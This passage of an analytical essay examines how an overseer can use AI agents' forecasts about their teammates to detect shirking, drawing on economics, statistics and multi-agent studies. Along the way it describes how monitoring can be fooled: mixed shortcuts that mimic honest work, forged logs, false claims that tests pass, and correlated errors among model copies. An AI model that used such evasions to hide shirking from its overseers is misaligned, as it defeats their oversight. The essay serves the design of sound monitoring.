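The closest human test of cross-forecasts is in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (Hussam, Rigol and Roth, 2022), which examined how much neighbors know about each other and whether they will say it. The researchers worked in Amravati, a city in the Indian state of Maharashtra, with 1,345 people who ran very small businesses such as tailoring, food stalls and grocery shops. They put close neighbors into groups of about five and asked each person to predict who in the group would gain the most from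 a $100 grant. Participants ranked their neighbors' business prospects; they did not give probabilities or forecast effort.

Participants knew each other well. The paper's 2020 draft reports that, on average, they had visited each fellow group member 22 times in the previous month, and that two thirds had a relative or close friend in the group. They made their rankings behind privacy screens. Animated videos explained that the question was about how much a neighbor's monthly profit would grow, not how large it already was. Participants ranked each other within the group and also judged which fifth of the wider community each person belonged in. The main results use the community rankings.

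Hussam and colleagues then gave the grant to a random third of the participants. Nobody can observe what a grant did for a particular person, because nobody knows how she would have fared without it. But among people whom neighbors had ranked alike, the difference between those who won a grant and those who didn't gives the average return. It came to 9.4% of the grant per month across the whole sample. The draft's estimates imply these monthly returns for each third of the ranking:

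| Neighbors' prediction | Return in household income | Return in business profits |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom third | −7.5% | 2.5% |
| Middle third | 0.1% | 4.5% |
| Top third | 30.2% | 24.3% |

The estimates for the bottom third are not statistically distinguishable from zero, and those for the middle third do not differ significantly from those for the bottom third. Nearly all of the measurable gain went to people their neighbors had ranked at the top. Hussam and colleagues calculated that using these rankings to allocate the grants would have roughly tripled the total return.

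The neighbors' combined rankings predicted returns better with each neighbor added, up to the four that most groups could supply. Including the entrepreneur's ranking of herself made no significant difference.

A lender might have learned as much from a survey of education, assets and sales. The original paper rated such a survey about as informative as the rankings, but Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, found a coding error in that comparison. In their corrected estimates, the survey does slightly better on its own. People in the survey's top third earned extra monthly profits equal to 25.8% of the grant, against 24.3% for people in the neighbors' top third. Using both sources raised the figure to 37.8%, so neighbors knew something that the survey didn't capture. The main results held in the replication. When Masetto and Ubfal analyzed men and women separately,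 the difference between the top and middle thirds was statistically significant in most comparisons for men, but not for women.

### What stakes and payment changed

Participants made these forecasts before they had any reason to think their answers would affect who got a grant. To test the effect of such stakes, Hussam and colleagues told half of the groups that whoever was ranked highest on later questions would receive extra tickets in the grant lottery. Those questions were about income, assets and expected profits, so we can't tell from the experiment how stakes would have affected the forecasts of returns.

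To measure accuracy, the researchers compared the rankings with what each household had reported in an earlier survey. Without stakes, a person whom neighbors ranked one percentile higher was about 0.24 percentiles higher in the survey. With stakes, the figure fell 30%, to about 0.17. The drop was 34% for individual rankings, before averaging. Neighbors could have scored well on income and profits by repeating boasts that a household had also made to the surveyor. This can't explain their accuracy on assets, which they ranked at least as well and which surveyors checked in person.

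People favored their relatives and those the rest of the group had identified as their closest friends. Some may also have wanted to help poorer neighbors, since the lottery rewarded whoever was ranked richest, but that would not explain why they favored family and friends. Making participants rank the group, so that raising one person meant lowering another, did not noticeably reduce the distortion.

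Hussam and colleagues tried two remedies, each in half of the groups. The first paid people for truthfulness. Those who said what they believed earned about 100 rupees on average, or two thirds of a day's wage. The payment formula scored each answer against what other members answered and predicted, without using the true figures. The second remedy made answers public by having group members sit in a circle after each question with their answers in front of them.

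When nothing was at stake, either payment or publicity roughly doubled the accuracy of people's private rankings of each other, from 0.15. When grants were at stake, payment still added 0.14 to the accuracy of private rankings, more than doubling it, while publicity had no significant effect. Publicity may encourage both favoritism and honesty, since relatives can see who failed to help them and everyone else can see who cheated. Using both together brought no clear extra benefit.

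The result for payment under stakes is promising but uncertain. Its standard error is 0.08, so chance could plausibly account for much of it. Averaged over public and private groups, payment added 0.09, which nearly offset the distortion but narrowly missed statistical significance. Neither remedy improved what people said about themselves. The payments were cheap. For the question about returns, they came to roughly 40 rupees per grant, while a winner in the top third earned about 1,460 rupees more each month, though a lender might not be able to collect much of that gain.

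Payment may have worked partly by making people think harder, since it improved accuracy even when no grant depended on the answers. But people favored their relatives somewhat in that case too, and payment reduced that favoritism. Participants never saw the payment formula. Hussam and colleagues judged it too complex to explain and told them only that they would earn more by answering honestly, so the experiment can't show what people would do once they had learned from experience which answers earned the most.

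## When does a forecast about a teammate reveal shirking?

An overseer who collects cross-forecasts hopes that teammates, like the neighbors in Amravati, will tell her some of what she can't see. How much she can conclude from a low forecast depends on how reliably the forecaster sees its teammate's work and on how common shirking is. We can calculate this exactly in the example of agents A and B.

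### What one low forecast is worth

As before, A works with probability 0.9. Now suppose that B gets a glimpse of A's work, and that this signal is right 80% of the time, whether A works or shirks and whatever B does itself. In 100 projects, B can expect the following:

| | Good signal | Bad signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worked | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| A shirked | 2 | 8 | 10 |

B should put the chance that A worked at 72/74, or 0.97, after a good signal and at 18/26, or 0.69, after a bad one. If B is honest, an overseer who hears 0.69 knows that B saw a bad signal, and she should put the chance that A shirked at 31%. That is about three times her estimate before the forecast, but A still probably worked.

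The same calculation is quicker in odds. The odds that A shirked start at 1 to 9. A bad signal is four times as likely if A shirked (0.8) as if A worked (0.2), so it multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9, or a probability of 31%. A good signal divides the odds by four. Statisticians call the multiplier the likelihood ratio. In Holmström's model of pay, the best contract uses the same ratio to reward results that are more likely under high effort and penalize those more likely under low effort.

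B's forecast also helps the overseer tell which teammate is more likely to have shirked. If she knew only that the project had failed, she would put the probability of shirking at about 20% for each. If B had also forecast 0.69 before the result came in, the probability should be 51% for A and 18% for B. If B had forecast 0.97, it should be 6% for A and 21% for B.

False alarms limit what the overseer can conclude from a bad signal. Because A usually works, even a fairly reliable B sees more bad signals from honest work (18) than from shirking (8). If B caught 95% of shirking instead of 80% but still misjudged 20% of honest work, a bad signal would raise the overseer's estimate of the chance that A shirked to only 35%. If B still caught 80% of shirking but misjudged only 5% of honest work, that estimate would rise to 64%. When a signal is equally accurate for work and shirking, a bad reading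 makes shirking more likely than not only if the signal errs less often than A shirks, which here requires an accuracy above 90%.

Telling agents to find culprits can also reduce a team's output when there are none. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026), teams of four AI agents with no misbehaving member produced 37.5% less in a cooking game when their instructions told them to identify who was causing a breakdown.

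The step from B's low forecast to A's shirking rests on these premises:

- What B sees depends on what A did on this project.
- Shirking changes what B sees in a way that inability and bad luck do not.
- B judges its evidence correctly and states its belief honestly.
- The overseer knows what B would have forecast without the signal.
- If several teammates make forecasts, they make their mistakes independently.
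- The forecast is about A's action alone, not about the whole project.

### The act or the habit

If B sees none of A's work, its honest forecast stays at 0.90 whatever A does. The forecast then gives the overseer no evidence about A, but she can notice that it never changes.

A forecast based on A's track record is harder to recognize. Suppose B has seen nothing of the current project but knows that A shirked on 31 of its last 100 projects. B will forecast 0.69, just as it would after a bad signal about an agent with the usual record. The overseer should put the chance of shirking at 31% in both cases, but the forecasts support different conclusions because only the second reflects evidence from the current project.

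Legal philosophers have a puzzle with the same structure. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) describes a bus that causes harm. In one version, an eyewitness who is right about 70% of the time identifies it as a Blue Bus Company bus. In the other, nobody saw it, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts readily rely on the eyewitness but typically not on the market share, although the probabilities are equal.

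Enoch and colleagues explain the difference with a test they call sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it if it had been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the eyewitness would probably have said so, but Blue Bus would still have owned 70% of the buses. Likewise, if A had worked, B would probably have forecast 0.97 if it saw a signal, but still 0.69 if it relied on the record.

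They argue that this should matter in law because of incentives. If a penalty depends only on A's record, A can't escape it by working today. Working today can still improve A's future record, which gives A some reason to work. The overseer can also sensibly use the record to decide whom to audit, but it doesn't justify her holding A responsible for this particular failure.

B may well use both the agent's usual rate of shirking and the signal about this project. To separate the two, the overseer could ask B for one forecast before it looks and another afterwards. If the agent shirks 31% of the time, B should first forecast a 0.69 chance that it will work rather than shirk, then 0.36 after a bad signal. The change reflects what B learned about this project.

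B's signal must also distinguish work from the kind of shirking that tempts A. If B sees only that A opened a file, its signal is the same whether A read or skimmed the file. Holmström's original informativeness principle relied on the first-order approach, a mathematical shortcut that compares the intended effort only with efforts close to it. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) gives a condition for a signal to be valuable that also accounts for larger departures, such as skipping the task.

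### Shirking or inability

Teammates often see the quality of A's part but not the effort that went into it. Suppose A shirks on 10 of 100 projects. A's part is always poor when A shirks, but it is also poor on one in five of the projects where A works, because some tasks are beyond A. B can always tell a poor part from a good one. B will then see 10 poor parts from shirking and 18 from honest work, so a poor part means a 36% chance that A shirked. Asking more teammates won't raise that figure, because they all see the same poor part and none of them can see why it is poor.

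Economists call the problem of hidden ability adverse selection. Malenfant distinguishes it from moral hazard by timing, since adverse selection involves a type hidden before the interaction begins and moral hazard involves an action hidden during it. Teachers who assign group projects can also mistake inability for shirking. In work described by Faculty Focus, Lynne Freeman and Luke Greenacre point out that students who contribute little to a group are sometimes struggling with the material rather than being lazy.

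*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) models AI agents that can hide a capability but can't fake one. An able agent can therefore pass off shirking as inability, but good work shows that an agent has the ability. If A has repeatedly done well on similar tasks, the overseer can mostly rule out inability, so if A then does its part badly, that is stronger evidence of shirking. It could still be bad luck, since even an able and diligent agent sometimes does a task badly.

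Whether a forecast reveals shirking also depends on the wording of the question. The answer to "Did A make a useful contribution?" depends on A's ability and luck as well as its effort. A question about a specific action, such as "Did A run the tests before submitting?", avoids this problem, but B can answer it only if it has some evidence of that action.

### From the number back to the evidence

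An honest B may still misjudge its evidence. If it thinks its signal is right 95% of the time when the true figure is 80%, then after a bad signal it will forecast a 0.32 probability that A worked, instead of 0.69. An overseer who trusts that forecast will accuse A too readily. But with enough audits, she would find that A worked on 69% of the projects for which B forecast 0.32, and she could correct for B's overconfidence as long as that overconfidence stayed the same. Deliberate misreporting is harder to correct, because B can adapt to the correction.

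The overseer also needs to know B's forecast before it saw the signal. Suppose B has good reason to think that A shirks only 1% of the time. After a bad signal, its honest forecast that A works is 0.96. If the overseer assumes that B started from 0.90, she will wrongly conclude that the signal was good. She can avoid this mistake by comparing B's odds that A shirks with and without the signal, because a bad signal multiplies those odds by four whatever B's starting point.

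This becomes a problem if the overseer uses B's forecasts to get A to work. When A and B split the proceeds equally, A needed another 5 to want to work. Suppose the overseer also pays A 30 times B's forecast. On average, B forecasts 0.92 when A works and 0.75 when A shirks, so working now earns A an extra 5, just enough. But if the scheme succeeds and shirking falls to 1%, B will come to expect A to work, and its forecasts will hardly respond to what it sees. Working will then add only about 0.65 to A's payment, and A will prefer to shirk again.

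If B is certain that A will work, it forecasts a probability of 1 whatever it sees, much as the overseer in Holmström's model has nothing left to infer. B's signal is still just as informative, but the forecast no longer reflects it. The overseer could avoid this by tying A's pay to the change in B's odds, or by asking B what it saw instead of what it believes.

### Several teammates

One bad signal leaves A probably innocent, so the overseer has reason to ask more teammates. If two see bad signals and make their mistakes independently, the odds that A shirked are 4 × 4 × 1/9, or 16 to 9, which is 64%. Three bad signals bring the figure to 88%. How much shirking she catches depends on how much agreement she requires:

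| The overseer suspects A when bad signals come from | Shirking she catches | Honest work she suspects | Chance that a suspect shirked |
|---|---|---|---|
| her only observer | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| both of two observers | 64% | 4% | 64% |
| at least two of three | 90% | 10% | 49% |
| all three | 51% | 0.8% | 88% |

Averaging the forecasts would waste this information. If two teammates each forecast 0.69, the average is 0.69, but their combined signals justify 0.36. If one forecasts 0.97 and the other 0.69, the average is 0.83, but the signals cancel and the forecast should be 0.90. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, conclude that averaging can be justified as a procedure but not as a way of getting at the truth. Multiplying, as in the odds calculation, is appropriate when forecasters have private information, and the geometric mean is appropriate when they share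 the same information. The geometric mean of two forecasts of 0.69 is 0.69.

The agents can also combine their signals themselves. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) describes a mechanism in which agents with independent signals forecast one after another. Each agent sees the previous forecast and is rewarded according to how much its own forecast improves the score. In the paper's simulations, agents that learned under this rule performed about as well as a calculation with access to everyone's signals. If three teammates of A forecast this way and all saw bad signals, their forecasts would be 0.69, 0.36 and 0.12. The second and third teammates need to know whether their signals are new evidence, because a teammate that sees the same thing as the one before should leave the forecast unchanged.

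Independence is the weak point when the teammates are AI agents. Suppose that with some probability all of A's observers get the same signal, right or wrong, and otherwise their signals are independent. That probability is then the correlation between their errors, and it has a large effect:

| Correlation between errors | Chance of shirking after two bad signals | After three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 88% |
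| 0.3 | 46% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 38% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 32% | 32% |

At a correlation of 0.9, three witnesses are worth barely more than one.

Errors that highly correlated do occur. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, had 15 openly available models make rough estimates of unknown quantities. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, and those of answers from different models 0.591. If ρ is the correlation, N answers are worth as much as

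N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Thirty copies of one model therefore count as about 1.1 independent estimators, and thirty different models as about 1.65. In the experiment, teams of thirty copies reduced a single agent's error by a median of only 1.7%.

On any given question, the copies' answers scattered independently around the same wrong value, so the copies weren't influencing one another. For A's observers, the equivalent would be careful work that looks careless to every copy that reads it. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but did not change the shared error, so an overseer should not take agreement after a discussion as further confirmation.

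Using models from different developers probably helps somewhat, but there is evidence that they share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answer a question wrongly, they choose the same wrong answer far more often than chance would predict. This was especially common for models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and for more accurate models, so better models may not solve the problem. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows mathematically that if every pair of models is equally correlated, adding more models need not drive the chance of error to zero.

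In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Shared errors can't fully explain the vote's lower accuracy, because the vote also weighted weak and strong models equally.

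*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) finds an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecast errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study. The measure also overstates how much the models' misjudgments overlap, because Spiro defines error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors simply because the outcomes were the same for both.

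None of these experiments had models watch a teammate. The correlation could be lower in that setting if each agent saw a different part of the work. In Amravati, each added neighbor improved the combined prediction, perhaps because neighbors met the same person on different occasions. An overseer of AI agents may learn more from one additional agent that sees a different part of A's work than from many more copies that see the same part.

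### Forecasting the project instead

An overseer might prefer to ask B about the project. She will learn for free whether it succeeded, whereas she may need an audit to find out whether A worked. The difficulty, as before, is that B's forecast of success also reflects its own effort:

| | B worked | B shirked |
|---|---|---|
| B saw a good signal | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| B saw a bad signal | 0.71 | 0.41 |

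All four forecasts differ, so an overseer who knew every probability exactly could work out both what B saw and what B did. In practice, she would have trouble working out what B saw, because a bad signal about A lowers the forecast by only 0.08, while B's own shirking lowers it by 0.30. If B worked, saw a good signal and thought the project slightly harder than usual, it might also forecast 0.71, and the overseer would mistake its view of the project for a bad signal about A.

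B also has less reason to report its signal precisely when it forecasts the project. Suppose B sees a bad signal but gives the forecast that would fit a good one. On a cross-forecast, B misstates its belief by 0.28 and loses the square of that, 0.079, from its average quadratic score. On a project forecast, B misstates its belief by 0.084 and loses 0.007, about an eleventh as much. A small benefit from misreporting, or the small effort of looking carefully, could easily outweigh the smaller loss.

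If B has shirked, it faces a further problem, because an honest forecast of 0.49 reveals that it shirked. But in a cross-forecast about A, B can be truthful without revealing anything about its own effort, at least as long as B can see A's work equally well whether or not B works.

### Evidence about the forecaster

B's forecast is evidence about A, but we learn about B from the accuracy of its forecasts over many projects. Even an accurate forecaster can easily give a misleading forecast on a single project. If B forecasts a 0.69 chance that A works and an audit finds that A worked, B has not made a mistake, because A should work on 69% of such occasions.

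With an 80% signal, an honest B scores 0.925 on average, slightly more than the 0.91 it would get by always forecasting 0.90. This difference is small relative to the variation in individual scores, so the overseer would need to audit about 180 projects before it reached two standard errors. She could tell sooner whether B's forecasts are informative by checking whether A shirked more often after B's low forecasts than after its high ones.

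Scores also depend on whom an agent is forecasting. If B never checks on A, it can still score 0.99 by forecasting 0.99 when A works 99% of the time, but it can score only 0.75 when A works half the time. The overseer should therefore compare each agent's score with what it could have scored from its teammate's usual behavior alone. Even an agent that beats this benchmark may have had a better view of its teammate's work rather than been more diligent.

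An agent's forecast about a teammate can also reveal the agent's own type. Bergemann and colleagues give an example with two agents, each of which is privately of type H or type L. Half the time both are H, and otherwise exactly one is L. An H agent thinks its partner is H with probability 2/3, while an L agent is certain of it. An honest agent that says its partner is certainly H therefore reveals that it is L itself. Their general result requires different types of the same agent to hold different beliefs about the others, because otherwise those beliefs could not reveal the agent's type. In the running example, A and B decide independently whether to work, so B's forecast about A does not reveal whether B worked. It would if both agents had shirked for a common reason, such as an instruction that neither of them understood.

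## What must agents be able to see of each other?

In the calculations above, B had a glimpse of A's work that was right 80% of the time. Whether teammates get such a glimpse depends on who works with whom, in what order they act, and which records they can open. The overseer decides much of this.

Call whatever an agent learns about the team's work its signals. For cross-forecasts to show who shirked, four things have to be true of every agent in the team:

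- When it shirks, the signals of at least one teammate change in frequency.
- No other agent's shirking produces the same change.
- The signals reach the teammate before it makes its forecast.
- The agent can't produce the signals of honest work without doing the work.

Timing is the simplest of these requirements, but an overseer can still get it wrong. If B has to forecast before it reviews A's code, its forecast only repeats A's usual rate of work. If B reviews the code too early, it can't see that A will skip the last check.

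### Shortcuts that imitate work

An agent can usually shirk in more than one way, and by mixing shortcuts it may be able to produce the same signals as honest work. Obara and Rahman (2006), in *Secret Contracts for Efficient Partnerships*, give an abstract example. Suppose B can work carefully or take one of two shortcuts, and A can run one of two tests on the result. Each test raises a flag with these probabilities:

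| | B takes shortcut 1 | B takes shortcut 2 | B works carefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| A runs test 1 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| A runs test 2 | 0% | 100% | 33% |

If B knows that A will run test 1, it can choose between the shortcuts by coin toss, and the test will raise a flag half the time, as it would after careful work. If B knows that A will run test 2, it can match the flag rate of careful work by taking shortcut 2 one time in three. But no single mix of shortcuts matches that rate on both tests. If the overseer secretly tells A which test to run and varies her choice, B can't shirk without changing how often at least one test raises a flag.

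In general, let q(w) be the list of signal probabilities when an agent works, with a separate entry for each thing its teammates might be doing. Let q(b) be the same list when it does b instead. The agent's shirking is detectable if

q(w) ≠ Σ λ_b · q(b)

for all weights λ_b that are at least 0 and add up to 1. In other words, no mixture of shortcuts may reproduce the signals of work. Obara and Rahman prove that if everyone sees the same signals and the payments needn't balance, this condition is exactly what an overseer needs to be able to motivate any team to carry out any plan, at least approximately.

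When agents see different things, the overseer has to rely on their reports. In this case, Obara and Rahman treat an agent's action and how it misreports as a single deviation. By the same logic, skipping the work and faking the log is one more shortcut, and the overseer can't detect it if it produces the same signals as doing the work.

Partial forgery makes a signal weaker but still informative. If A can disguise half of the shirking that B would otherwise have caught, a bad signal only doubles the odds that A shirked, raising the probability from 10% to 18% instead of to 31%.

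### One alarm for two agents

Now suppose A and B each write half of a program, and C joins the halves and runs it. The run fails 20% of the time if both worked and 80% of the time if at least one shirked. As before, A and B each work with probability 0.9.

After a failed run, C should put the chance that somebody shirked at 48%, but the chance that A shirked at only 25%, and the same for B. Its honest cross-forecast is then 0.75 for each. After a successful run, it is 0.97 for each. Because the two forecasts are always equal, C can't tell A from B any better than an overseer who sees only the joint outcome.

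A separate test of A's half would help. Suppose it is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent of whether the run fails:

| After a failed run | Chance that A shirked | Chance that B shirked |
|---|---|---|
| No separate test | 25% | 25% |
| A's half fails its test | 58% | 19% |
| A's half passes its test | 8% | 29% |

If A's half passes, C has more reason to suspect B, even though it has never looked at B's half on its own.

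### Someone who could not have done it

The overseer needs evidence that distinguishes A from B to name the shirker. She needs less if she only wants to give everyone a reason to work. Rahman and Obara (2010), in *Mediated Partnerships*, show that identifying someone who is innocent can be enough.

Suppose everyone can see whether the joined program crashes, and C's only job is to write the manual. After a crash, the overseer can't tell whether A or B shirked, but she knows C didn't cause it. She can fine A and B 10 each and give the 20 to C. A and B lose money if they make a crash more likely, C can't cause one, and no money leaves the team. If C's shirking could also cause crashes, she would have to fine all three, and somebody outside the team would have to take the money, as in Holmström's solution.

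Obara and Rahman's exact condition is that the overseer can detect shirking and can always rule out at least one agent in the team as the cause of a change in the signals. She may be unable to tell whether A or B caused it, as long as she can rule out someone else. This condition secures incentives but doesn't identify who shirked. If A shirks anyway, B pays the same fine, and the overseer doesn't know which of them to replace.

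What if everyone's shirking looks the same, as in the joint project of A and B? The overseer can then create a difference by changing what she asks of them. When A and B split the proceeds equally, each was 5 better off shirking. Obara and Rahman's "secret principal" removes this temptation:

- With probability 0.9, the overseer asks both agents to work, and no extra money changes hands.
- Otherwise, she picks one of them at random and secretly tells it to shirk. That agent has to pay the other 317 if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails.

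An agent she asks to work doesn't know whether its teammate is working. There is a 1 in 19 chance that the teammate has instructions to shirk, and in that case working raises the agent's chance of receiving 317 by 0.3. This is worth 5 on average, just enough to make the agent work. The payments stay within the team, and idle agents cost the team only 1 per project on average.

The scheme works because the overseer knows what one agent was supposed to do. If she told A to shirk, a failure counts only against B. But the payments are large, and they grow as she uses the scheme less often. If she used it on one project in a hundred, the payment would have to exceed 3,300. The scheme would fail if A told B what she had told it to do.

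### Rings, stars and chains

We can draw who sees whom as a graph, with an arrow from each watcher to the agent it watches. An arrow should mean that the watcher's signal is about that agent alone, so C's run of the joined program doesn't count as an arrow to either A or B. With five agents, three simple patterns are:

- a ring: A → B → C → D → E → A
- a star: A → B, A → C, A → D and A → E
- a chain: E → D → C → B → A

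In the two-way versions below, each pair of connected agents watch each other.

| Pattern | Arrows | Agents with a watcher | Agents with two or more watchers | Agents without a watcher if the busiest one stops looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Chain | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Two-way ring | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Two-way star | 8 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Everyone watches everyone | 20 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

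In a ring, each agent watches one other agent, so everyone is watched, but the overseer can't compare two forecasts about the same agent. In a star, the agent at the center can judge all the others by the same standard, but nobody watches it, and the overseer learns nothing if it stops watching. In a two-way ring, each agent watches both its neighbors, so the overseer gets two forecasts about each agent. If they conflict, she knows that the watchers saw or judged the work differently, but not which of them was right. The second forecast adds little if both watchers tend to make the same mistakes.

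Winter (2006), in *Co-location and Incentives*, compares such patterns by how much the overseer must pay to get everybody to work. In his model, an arrow means that an agent sees a teammate's effort before choosing its own. Nobody reports anything, and the overseer pays only if the whole project succeeds.

Suppose three agents have one task each, and the project succeeds only if all three tasks do. A task always succeeds if its agent works and succeeds half the time if it shirks. Work costs an agent 20. Winter's formula then gives the following payments on success:

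| Who sees whom | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees anybody | 40 | 40 | 40 | 120 |
| B and C both see A | 22.9 | 40 | 40 | 102.9 |
| C sees A and B | 26.7 | 26.7 | 40 | 93.3 |
| C sees B, and B sees A | 22.9 | 26.7 | 40 | 89.5 |

If nobody sees A, its shirking cuts the chance of success from 1 to 1/2, and A must be paid 40 to make working worthwhile. In the chain, B shirks if it sees A shirk, because the project is now less likely to succeed and B's effort is therefore worth less. C then shirks too. A's shirking therefore cuts the chance of success to 1/8, so a payment of 22.9 is enough to make A work.

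Winter proves that a chain, in which B sees A and C sees B, is the cheapest pattern for the overseer and that no observation at all is the most expensive. Letting C see A directly as well would save the overseer nothing, because A's shirking already affects C through B. The direct view does matter for a cross-forecast, because if C sees only that B shirked, it can't tell whether B shirked first or was responding to A.

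Winter's model excludes rings, since two agents can't each see the other's choice before making their own. Cross-forecasts can go around a ring, because the agents can all finish their work before anyone looks at it. But by then they can't respond to shirking by shirking themselves, so the overseer loses the savings Winter describes, at least on a single project.

Those savings also depend on the tasks being complements, meaning that each agent's effort is worth more when the others work. If either of two agents could finish the project alone, B would have more reason to work after seeing A shirk, so A would lose nothing by being seen shirking. Winter concludes that a kitchen making turkey sandwiches should seat a bread cutter with a mayonnaise spreader and a turkey slicer, not with other bread cutters. That may not be the best arrangement for cross-forecasts, because another bread cutter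 can probably judge better how carefully someone cuts bread.

Winter cites a study by Teasley and colleagues (2002) as evidence that visibility helps. It found that software teams sharing a "war room" were twice as productive as similar teams in closed offices. But people in one room can also talk more easily, so the comparison doesn't show that seeing each other's effort made the teams more productive.

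### Where the overseer should look herself

An overseer who can also check on agents directly should spend less on doing so where peers already provide discipline. Gershkov and Winter (2014), in *Formal vs. Informal Monitoring in Teams*, study agents who work one after another and sometimes see what earlier agents did. The overseer can buy a signal about each agent's effort, and she does best to pay an agent only if the project succeeds and the signal indicates work. Her expected payment to the agent is then

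π · P · e / (π · P − (1 − π) · Q).

Here π is the probability that her signal is right, and e is the cost of effort. P is the project's chance of success if everyone works, and Q is its chance if this agent shirks and later agents respond to what they see.

In a team of two with the same kind of tasks as before, suppose B always sees what A did. Without signals of her own, the overseer has to pay A 26.7 and B 40. Signals that are right 80% of the time reduce the expected payments to 21.3 and 22.9. She saves 17.1 by checking on B but only 5.3 by checking on A, because B already deters A from shirking. Gershkov and Winter show more generally that when tasks are complements and agents are otherwise alike, the overseer should monitor later agents more closely. The better agents can see each other, the less she should monitor anyone except the last. When tasks are substitutes, what peers can see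 doesn't affect how much she should monitor.

In this model, peers never tell the overseer what they saw. Gershkov and Winter note that the overseer could do better by tying an agent's pay to later agents' reports, but they leave this out to keep contracts simple and avoid conditions that are hard to verify.

An overseer with several monitors must also decide whether each should concentrate on one agent or look at several. Baldenius, Melumad and Ziv (2002), in *Monitoring in Multiagent Organizations*, find that this depends on how the errors in a monitor's signals are related. Suppose monitor C marks every agent 10 points too low. If C marks both A and B, the difference between their marks is still correct, but if C marks A and an accurate monitor D marks B, A looks 10 points worse than it should compared with B. A monitor whose errors tend to go in the same direction should therefore look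 at several agents. If its errors tend to offset each other, it should concentrate on one agent, so that they cancel out in that agent's total.

Baldenius and colleagues also find that any monitor submitting only one combined figure should always concentrate on a single agent, because a combined figure doesn't show how the agents compare. An overseer who has C watch both A and B should therefore ask for a separate forecast about each. But Baldenius and colleagues assume that monitors have no interests of their own, which an overseer can't assume about teammates.

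Sometimes the overseer can check only the joint results of a few groups. Halac and colleagues find that, to be sure everyone works, she should make the groups the same size and include in each both agents who find effort easy and agents who find it hard.

### Reading a plan from behavior

Agents can sometimes work out what their teammates are doing without reports or shared records. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (Kaminka and Tambe, 2000) studied software agents that piloted helicopters in a battlefield simulation. In one exercise, three pilots were supposed to fly to a certain point, where two attackers would land while a scout flew ahead. During one run, an attacker's sensor missed the point, so the attacker flew on with the scout. The pilots didn't notice, although human observers usually spotted such failures quickly.

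Constant radio contact was impractical, and sometimes the radio itself had failed. Kaminka and Tambe instead had each pilot watch the others and list every plan that could explain their behavior. An attacker that had landed might be waiting at the point or obeying an order to halt. A scout that flew on might have reached the point or missed it. The pilot then had to choose between these explanations:

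- If it assumes as much agreement as the behavior allows, it never raises a false alarm, but it can miss a disagreement.
- If it assumes as much disagreement as the behavior allows, it never misses one, but it raises false alarms.

Kaminka and Tambe went through all eight combinations of pilots seeing or missing the point. In six of them, the pilots followed different plans. An attacker that assumed agreement caught four of those six. When it assumed disagreement, it raised an alarm in all eight cases, including the two where the pilots agreed. They prove that no fixed rule based only on how far the pilots seem to agree can avoid both missed disagreements and false alarms. But a pilot can compare the two assumptions and check further only when they lead to different conclusions, which happened in four of the eight cases.

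The team caught more disagreements when every pilot watched. The scout caught all six, including the two that the attacker had missed. Disagreements were easier for the scout to detect, because attackers land under one plan and fly under the other, whereas the scout flies under both. Kaminka and Tambe call an agent whose behavior differs between two plans a key agent for those plans. If every pair of plans has a key agent, and the pilots watch the key agents, at least one pilot will notice every disagreement and nobody will raise a false alarm. This assumes that all pilots should be following the same plan, and that each pilot's list of explanations always includes the true one.

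An overseer looking for shirking would need more than this. If all three pilots miss the point, they agree with each other and nobody raises an alarm. The same would happen if every agent in a team skipped the same check. Detecting a disagreement doesn't show who is wrong, either. In one of the eight cases, both attackers missed the point and only the scout was right, so a majority vote would have blamed the scout. These pilots had faulty sensors and radios but weren't trying to hide anything. An agent that wanted to shirk could deliberately choose behavior that fits both plans, as the scout's did by accident.

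### What AI agents can see

Agents built on language models usually leave more to observe than a flight path. Suppose A has to fix a bug and test the fix, and B has to forecast whether A did both. B may see A's code, messages and test results. It may also see tool logs, in which the software running A records each command, and visible reasoning, the text A's model produces before it answers.

| Channel | What B can learn about A's effort | How far A controls it |
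|---|---|---|
| Shared code | Whether the fix is complete and works, but not which checks A made | A writes the code, but B can run it on inputs that A didn't choose |
| Messages | What A claims to have done | Completely |
| Test results | Whether the fix passes, though a failure may come from inability or bad luck | Completely if A writes the tests and reports the results, much less if B runs tests that A hasn't seen |
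| Tool logs | Which commands A ran and which files it opened, but not how carefully it read them | A chooses the commands but can't change the record, unless it can edit the log |
| Visible reasoning | What A considered, perhaps including a plan to skip a check | A's model writes all of it |

The most convenient evidence is often the easiest to fake. If A can write "all tests pass" whether or not it ran them, the message alone gives B no reason to change its forecast. A command log is much better evidence, because a log with no test command suggests that A skipped the tests. A could still run the tests and ignore the results, and the log would look the same as if A had acted on them. But B can rerun the tests and find the failures. To pass both checks, A would have to run the tests and submit a fix that passes them, and by then it would have done most of the assigned work.

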